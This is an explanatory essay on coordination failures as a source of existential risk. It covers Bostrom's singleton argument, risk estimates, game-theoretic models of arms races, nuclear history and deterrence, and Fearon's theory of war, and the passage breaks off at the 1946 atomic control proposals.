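# Global coordination problems as a source of existential risk: arms races, technology races, tragedies of the commons, and whether a single AI could end them

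## Bostrom's claim and the ideas needed to test it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Some of these risks are natural, such as a large asteroid impact. Others come from human activity, and some of those arise from coordination problems, in which actors who choose separately reach an outcome worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. This can happen even when nobody wants the disaster and everyone acts sensibly given what the others are doing. For example, two states each build weapons because the other might, a laboratory cuts its safety tests short because a rival is close behind, or countries each have good reason to burn fuel that warms the atmosphere for all.

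In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, could eliminate many "non-accidental anthropogenic existential risks" if it took sole control of the world, because there would no longer be rival powers whose separate choices produce them. Bostrom lists wars, technology races, undesirable forms of competition and evolution, and tragedies of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gets the whole benefit of using it but bears only part of the harm.

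*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

Bostrom adds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. This makes part of the 2014 claim true almost by definition, since a singleton has no rivals to compete with. It leaves open how much of the danger comes from failed coordination, how well people have contained that danger without a singleton, and what the downsides of creating one would be.

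The claim takes up a couple of sentences in an argument about the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. Bostrom would rather see superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), because a superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. Coordination is only one of the reasons, since a superintelligence could also fend off asteroids and would make fewer mistakes than people do. Those benefits require a capable, well-constructed machine, but the coordination benefit requires one that rules, so Bostrom qualifies it with "at least in scenarios where" a singleton forms. Bostrom also considers the creation of superintelligence a substantial existential risk itself, and gives reasons for wanting it later rather than sooner.

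### Which risks the claim covers

A catastrophe is existential only if it permanently thwarts humanity's potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for this reason, however terrible it would be for the cities hit. But a catastrophe can qualify without killing everyone. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three outcomes besides extinction: humanity stagnates for good, it reaches full technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed form, or it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count, which matters when the proposed solution is a permanent world ruler.

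Natural risks, such as a supervolcano eruption, would exist without people, while anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, arise from what people do. Anthropogenic risks are accidental when they come from error or malfunction, for example if a design fault let microscopic self-copying machines escape and consume the biosphere. They are non-accidental when they come from deliberate choices, as when governments build up nuclear arsenals. Each of these choices may be reasonable for whoever makes it.

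Accidents can be hard to separate from choices. Bostrom points out that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably create a significant risk of accidental war. A faulty radar might start that war, but the missiles would be there because of an arms race. Classifying such a war as an accident therefore understates what better coordination could have prevented.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a danger a state risk if it grows with the time spent exposed to it, and a step risk if it comes from a single transition. Living among armed states with no authority above them is a state risk. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war were 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the chance over a century would be about 9.5 per cent. Building a superintelligence might be a step risk, with the danger ending once the transition is over. Bostrom's solution therefore means taking one very large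 step to leave a dangerous state, and whether that is a good trade depends on the size of both risks.

### How much of the risk is man-made

Nobody knows those numbers, but people have tried to estimate them. The low estimate for natural risk is the best supported, because it rests on humanity's record of survival. Humanity has lasted roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Toby Ord, who makes this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord's total for the next hundred years is 1 in 6. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that well over 99 per cent of the risk is anthropogenic. Bostrom likewise attributes "the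 great bulk" of it to human activity, since people have no record of surviving technologies that do not exist yet.

Ord's breakdown matters more here than the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) lists his estimates as 1 in 10 for AI whose aims do not match humanity's, 1 in 30 for anthropogenic risks that nobody has foreseen, and only 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The last two are the textbook failures of global coordination, and on Ord's figures they contribute very little, while AI alone makes up more than half of the total. So if failed coordination accounts for much of existential risk, it must do so mainly through technologies still under development and the races to build them. This is awkward for Bostrom's claim, because AI, his proposed solution, is also the largest risk on Ord's list.

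The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a second set of figures. Its 169 participants included specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

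The superforecasters' median probability for a catastrophe killing on the order of a tenth of humanity was 4 per cent from nuclear war, about 2 per cent from AI, 1 per cent from natural pathogens and 0.8 per cent from engineered pathogens. A separate question on non-anthropogenic causes had a median of 0.05 per cent. Medians can't simply be added, but these figures put nature's share of the risk at roughly a tenth, far above Ord's estimate. Much of the gap comes from disease, because Ord does not class even naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk, on the grounds that air travel and medicine have changed how they spread. The superforecasters considered nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe on this scale, but AI more likely to cause extinction.

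These estimates deserve little trust. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants in the tournament changed their minds, although there was money for persuading others. A reader noted under the same announcement that, in a related survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. Experts may be less prone to this, but nobody in that discussion could say how much less.

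Track records have not settled the disagreement between the two groups either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That might be a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, but being wrong about benchmark scores does not necessarily mean they are wrong about extinction.

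More recent work has mostly criticised efforts to estimate existential risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Ranking threats by such guesses also introduces a bias, because the top threat probably ranks first partly due to errors that inflated its estimate. In a simulation of this process in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), the estimate for the top threat was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. The model depends heavily on its inputs, and titotal disclaims both expertise and rigour, but the direction of the bias is hard to dispute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for keeping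 such forecasts of AI risk out of government decisions.

So it seems safe to say that people pose most of the danger to themselves, though the size of that danger remains very uncertain. Ord and the tournament's organisers both sorted risks mainly by technology, and neither separated accidents from failures of coordination. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the risk a singleton would remove, and testing Bostrom's claim requires examining the cases one at a time.

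### Three games that look alike from outside

Game theory helps with this because "failure of coordination" covers several different situations, and a solution to one may not work for another. Suppose two powers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or to arm. In the three tables below, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better. The tables use the same four numbers in different arrangements.

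In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by arming alone and worst by holding back alone:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Both arming is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone.

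The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. Here each side likes joint restraint best of all:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm. A's better choice depends on how likely B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and arming is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better for A when *p* is above one half.

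Chicken is the game of two drivers speeding towards each other, where the one who swerves loses face and both die if neither does:

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both sides stand firm, they clash, which is the worst outcome for both, so each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are again two stable outcomes, but A and B disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, neither can tell what the other will do, each stands firm half the time, and they clash in one case out of four. A player can win by seeming unable to yield, which is why, as Bostrom notes, making one's own control systems deliberately risky can be a strategic advantage.

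In a stag hunt, assurance is enough to produce cooperation. If A can convince B that it is holding back and intends to continue, it is in B's interest to hold back too, without any need for punishment. Inspections, open budgets and even frank conversation can move both sides from the bad equilibrium to the good one, where neither has a reason to change course.

None of this works in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A arms and gets 4. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty is one way to change them. With the numbers above, any penalty greater than 1 for arming makes holding back the better choice, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be greater than 2, so enforcement and verification (the means of checking that others keep an agreement) can partly substitute for each other. But among sovereign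 states there is often nobody to impose the penalty, and a singleton would fill that role.

Repeated play is the other way out. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each side holds back until the other arms, then arms for ever. Holding back throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Arming now brings 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *d* is one third or more, so even a modest chance of meeting again can sustain cooperation without a ruler. But the argument needs a future in which to retaliate, so repetition helps least when the stakes are existential. A weapon that destroys the other side's capacity to respond, or a technology that gives its first owner a permanent lead, makes this the last round.

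Outside observers cannot easily tell which game states are playing. If two heavily armed states each say they would disarm if the other did, they could be stuck in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt or in the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma. A government that secretly prefers to be the only one armed has good reason to claim that it would disarm too, so these statements alone are weak evidence of which game it is.

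### The vulnerable world

New technology can change the payoffs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, a threshold well short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

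The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
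3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few (Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom then distinguishes four types of vulnerability, not all of which involve a failure of coordination. Type 1, "easy nukes", is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from, say, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Most people would never use one, but among billions some would, and hundreds of cities would be destroyed. The danger comes from the few people with a motive to use a weapon that anyone can make, so agreement among states would help only so far as it led to better policing.

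In Type 2b, "worse global warming", no single actor can do much harm, but a great many have ordinary reasons to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. The tragedies of the commons in the 2014 list are of this type, and they resemble a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players in structure. The "undesirable forms of competition", in which each competitor gives up a little of what it values to keep pace, seem to belong here too.

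Type 0 is bad luck, as when a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the Earth into "strange matter", contrary to the physicists' calculations. This is an accident in Bostrom's sense because well-coordinated actors would have run the experiment too. A singleton could prevent it only by knowing more physics, not by ending a rivalry.

That test is useful because some apparent accidents fail it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. But nuclear scientists got a later calculation badly wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the 1940s had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting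 the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They would surely have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was not waiting, and they might have tested the bomb anyway. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended it, but a technology race would have caused it.

Bostrom puts this case under Type 2a, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do things that risk it. Arms races belong there too. The main example is "safe first strike", an imagined Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side attacks first can destroy the other and survive almost unscathed.

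The stag hunt shows how little malice this requires. If "arms" now means "strikes first", and a side that holds back while the other strikes gets −20 instead of 0, both powers still like peace best. But holding back is now worth 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*), against 3*p* + (1 − *p*) for striking, so it is better only when *p* is above 21/22, or about 95 per cent. A doubt of one in twenty is now enough to make striking first the better choice, whereas before the change it took a doubt of more than one in two. Each side can also work this out about the other, which gives both another reason to doubt.

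## The nuclear arms race: how states that fear war prepare for it

The United States began building an atomic bomb in earnest in 1942 because its scientists feared that Germany would have one first. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. They did, but *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Germany stopped treating the bomb as a priority at about the time the United States moved from research to production.

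By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he could not treat it as final. His caution was reasonable, because if a German bomb could have lost the Allies the war, even a small chance of one justified the effort. But a search that finds nothing cannot completely rule out a bomb, so by this reasoning only the rival's defeat can end the race. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found German papers in Strasbourg showing that there was no bomb. He later called this evidence "irrefutable", in a recollection included in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to Wellerstein, however,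 even Goudsmit wanted confirmation at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945.

Fear of a rival had started the project, but the project continued without it. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory to leave once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Among colleagues who shared Rotblat's doubts, the most common reason given for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, but some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no such doubts.

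### From the Soviet bomb to the missile gap

American intelligence then made the opposite mistake. According to the historian Houghton, officials and scientists agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. By then, the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, had already failed.

The United States next had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, whose explosive power has no obvious upper limit. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme. Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that opponents thought the American lead was large enough to survive a Soviet success, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman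 sided with the advocates in January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

American restraint might not have prevented this. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued either way. If so, the Soviet side was in a prisoner's dilemma, and no American assurance would have changed its choice. Sakharov was a physicist, not a decision-maker, so this is only informed opinion. It also does not refute the opponents' argument, which was only that the United States could safely wait.

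In the late 1950s the Americans again raced against forces that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union had bluffed to hide its weakness, and as a result it may have faced a larger American arsenal than if it had told the truth.

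### The security dilemma

The underlying problem is that when one state takes steps to protect itself, it often leaves other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever Britain intended. People in government can reason this way explicitly. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the Persian border. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

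The severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory and destroy the other side's army or to protect one's own. Suppose a state can offset every 100 its rival spends on attacking forces by spending 50 on defence. If the rival responds in the same proportion, the increases run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the race dies out. If offsetting 100 takes 200, the increases run 100, 200, 400, and the race ends only when one side runs out of money or attacks. An offensive advantage also makes crises more dangerous, because a state that lets its rival strike first may lose the means to fight.

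The other is whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | The dilemma remains, but states can often meet their security needs together |
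| Forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its generals believed that attackers had the advantage, a belief that trench warfare soon disproved.

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Missiles that can only hit cities are defensive, because a state can credibly use them only in retaliation, while a shield over a state's own cities is offensive, because it would let that state strike first without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are close to ideal defensive weapons. They are hard to find, and when Jervis wrote they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

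Land-based missiles are worse, especially when each carries several independently aimed warheads. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys only 50. With ten per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 by firing 20 and still have 80 left. Both sides now have a reason to shoot first, even though neither has become more hostile. Jervis remarks that the 1950s, when both sides relied on vulnerable forces, would have been even more dangerous if leaders had understood their position.

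A few hundred secure warheads would have been enough for each side to retaliate, but both kept building. Jervis considers two possible reasons. Governments may treat the number of weapons as a sign of power and will, so that falling behind looks like giving up. They may also want to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, which takes many more weapons than retaliation does. Jervis points out that both reasons rest on beliefs, which American policy could have influenced. By consistently calling numerical superiority meaningless, a superpower would have made it harder for its rival to gain anything from having more weapons.

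### The treaties, and the world after them

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences, which are offensive weapons by Jervis's reasoning, and to freeze the number of missile launchers. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Major reductions came after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. A 1987 treaty abolished the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I (1991) cut their long-range forces. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty.

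Relations had improved before the deep cuts began, so it is hard to say how much the treaties achieved by themselves. But the treaties also provided information. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and required them to exchange data and allow on-site inspections, so neither had to guess at the other's forces the way Compton or the missile-gap analysts had. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

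Nothing has replaced New START. When it expired, there was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, according to the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

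On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Officials had low hopes of a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought, and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) cites an analyst who thought China came out well because it had avoided committing to three-way arms talks, which it considers unfair.

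Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which Russia and the United States owned almost 86 per cent. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and they are doing so more and more slowly.

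China had about 620 warheads, up from around 600 a year before. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now keep up to 34 warheads with operational forces. They interpret this, and the early-warning system China is developing, as an attempt to ensure it could retaliate. That purpose is defensive, but to US officials the silos may look the same as preparations for offensive use.

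A three-sided race is also harder to settle, because two states can agree to be equal but three cannot each match the other two combined. If the United States insists on enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, each of them faces an arsenal larger than its own and has a reason to build more weapons. The end of New START has also removed the treaty declarations that outside estimates of American and Russian forces partly relied on.

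### Why rational states fight

The security dilemma explains why states arm, but states can arm without going to war. War is expensive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most earlier theories never explained why governments fail to find one.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. The width of this range, 20, is the combined cost of the war they avoid. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

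States can miss this range when one of them has private information. If a secret weapon leads B to believe that its chance of winning is 0.7, it will demand at least 60. A still wants 50, so no division of 100 satisfies both. B could reveal the weapon, but that might spoil its effect, and A would have reason to suspect a bluff, since a weaker B would make the same claim.

The other way is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a promise believable because it will later have reason to break it. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. B gets 30 by fighting now. If it waits, a later war will be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A will be able to demand everything. A would promise to be generous in order to avoid a war now, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. B therefore attacks, although both sides understand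 each other perfectly. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack by A.

A might try to pay in advance. Suppose the prize yields an income of 10 a year, with each year's income counting for 0.9 as much as the year before, which makes it worth 100 in total. If the shift in power comes after one year, the most A can offer is the whole of the first year's income. That is 10, and B still prefers the 30 it gets by fighting. Fearon's general condition for war is

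δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor (here 0.9), and *c*<sub>B</sub> is now B's cost of war in years of income. In the example the left side is 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.01. It takes a large and sudden shift to produce such a result, which is one reason to worry about decisive new weapons.

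A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but only 0.45 when B does, A will want at least 65 to stay peaceful and B at least 45, which adds up to 110. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars, since the powers that went to war in 1914 had had the same weapons for years, but thinks it narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other disputes harder to settle. Fearon is also sceptical of the stag hunt as an explanation of war, because two states that both preferred peace should be able to reach it by talking. A third explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon found this unpersuasive, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are also commitment problems.

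The United States was in B's position from 1945 to 1949, with a nuclear monopoly it was bound to lose, and did not attack. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe, and Washington thought the monopoly would last until 1953. States have attacked when the likely consequences looked less severe. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

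Fearon's theory also makes the case for a singleton more precise. An authority able to hold A to its promise would remove B's reason to fight. But any other limit on A's future strength might do the same if B can check it, and arms control can sometimes provide such a limit.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have tried to answer this by counting disputes between major powers, mostly from before the nuclear age. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, built an index of how fast both sides were arming before each dispute and found that arms races nearly always ended in war. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this and could not. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races against several lists of disputes. One of Sample's counts appears here with the other two:

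| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Wallace's method had serious faults. It could count a build-up by one side alone as a race, and it split the two world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, which supplied most of the positive cases. Diehl's recount could miss a real link, because 13 arms races are too few to show a moderate effect. Sample found a positive link between arms races and war with every combination of measures, even after removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many races that earlier counts listed as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states give much the same result. War followed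 21 per cent of the confrontations that came after a mutual build-up and 8 per cent of the rest.

Disputes after an arms race have turned into war roughly three times as often as other disputes, though most have not turned into war. This does not show that the arming caused the wars, because states arm when they expect to fight, and a quarrel over territory could produce both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for research that would separate a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one, which counts of this kind cannot do. The counts also include only disputes that broke out, so they miss any that a build-up deterred. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

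### Could a nuclear war be existential?

Blast, fire and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly in the countries under attack. The argument that a nuclear war would be a worldwide catastrophe rests mainly on nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the largest fires could carry it towards the stratosphere. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it higher, where there is no rain to wash it out, so it could stay there for years, blocking sunlight.

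In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed estimates of how smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth. They predicted temperatures far below freezing in the middle of continents. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a model that included winds and the moderating effect of the oceans, found a much milder cooling and called the apocalyptic version extremely improbable. Newer climate models revived the concern. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by 7 to 8°C on average, more than the difference between today and the last ice age. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effect of the same amount of soot on crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years.

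Critics of these models mostly dispute how much soot would form and how high it would rise, rather than how the climate would respond to it. When Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan in 2018, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock's group objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel. The historical evidence is thin and mixed. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to Sagan's warning, but smoke from large forest fires has since reached the stratosphere.

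Xia and colleagues' worst case of 150 million tonnes also assumes about 4,400 explosions over cities, which is more warheads than all nine nuclear states now have deployed, and a halt to international trade in food. Even then, a billion people or more would survive. A nuclear war on this scale would easily meet Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of that. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the coming century reflects the difference between a terrible war and one from which humanity never recovers.

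### Deterrence, agreements or luck

No nuclear power has used the bomb in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, which fits Fearon's model well. When war would do each side more harm than the prize is worth, both prefer any division of the prize to fighting. But that leaves open which division they will settle on, so a crisis turns into a game of chicken. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers at peace even without nuclear weapons. With only one Cold War to study, his claim is hard to disprove.

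Agreements played a smaller but real part. They protected each side's ability to retaliate and replaced some guesswork with inspection. But they came late. Washington and Moscow had no direct line until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

During that crisis American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts its captain considered firing, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Deterrence may have helped, since knowing the consequences of a mistake makes people careful, but those two men were on duty by chance.

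The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. The record becomes really surprising only at an annual risk of around 4 per cent, which would have left about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. Nuclear war is what Bostrom calls a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows the longer the world stays in the same situation. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war over the next hundred years would be about 63 per cent.

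## Two attempts to ban weapons by agreement: atomic energy in 1946 and biological weapons in 1972

In 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States offered to give up its own if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union would not agree. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1946 plan required more than the two powers would accept, while the 1972 treaty was easy to accept, partly because nobody could check whether a signatory was complying.

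### Why inspectors were not enough

The American offer grew out of seven weeks' work by five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started from, that countries should promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

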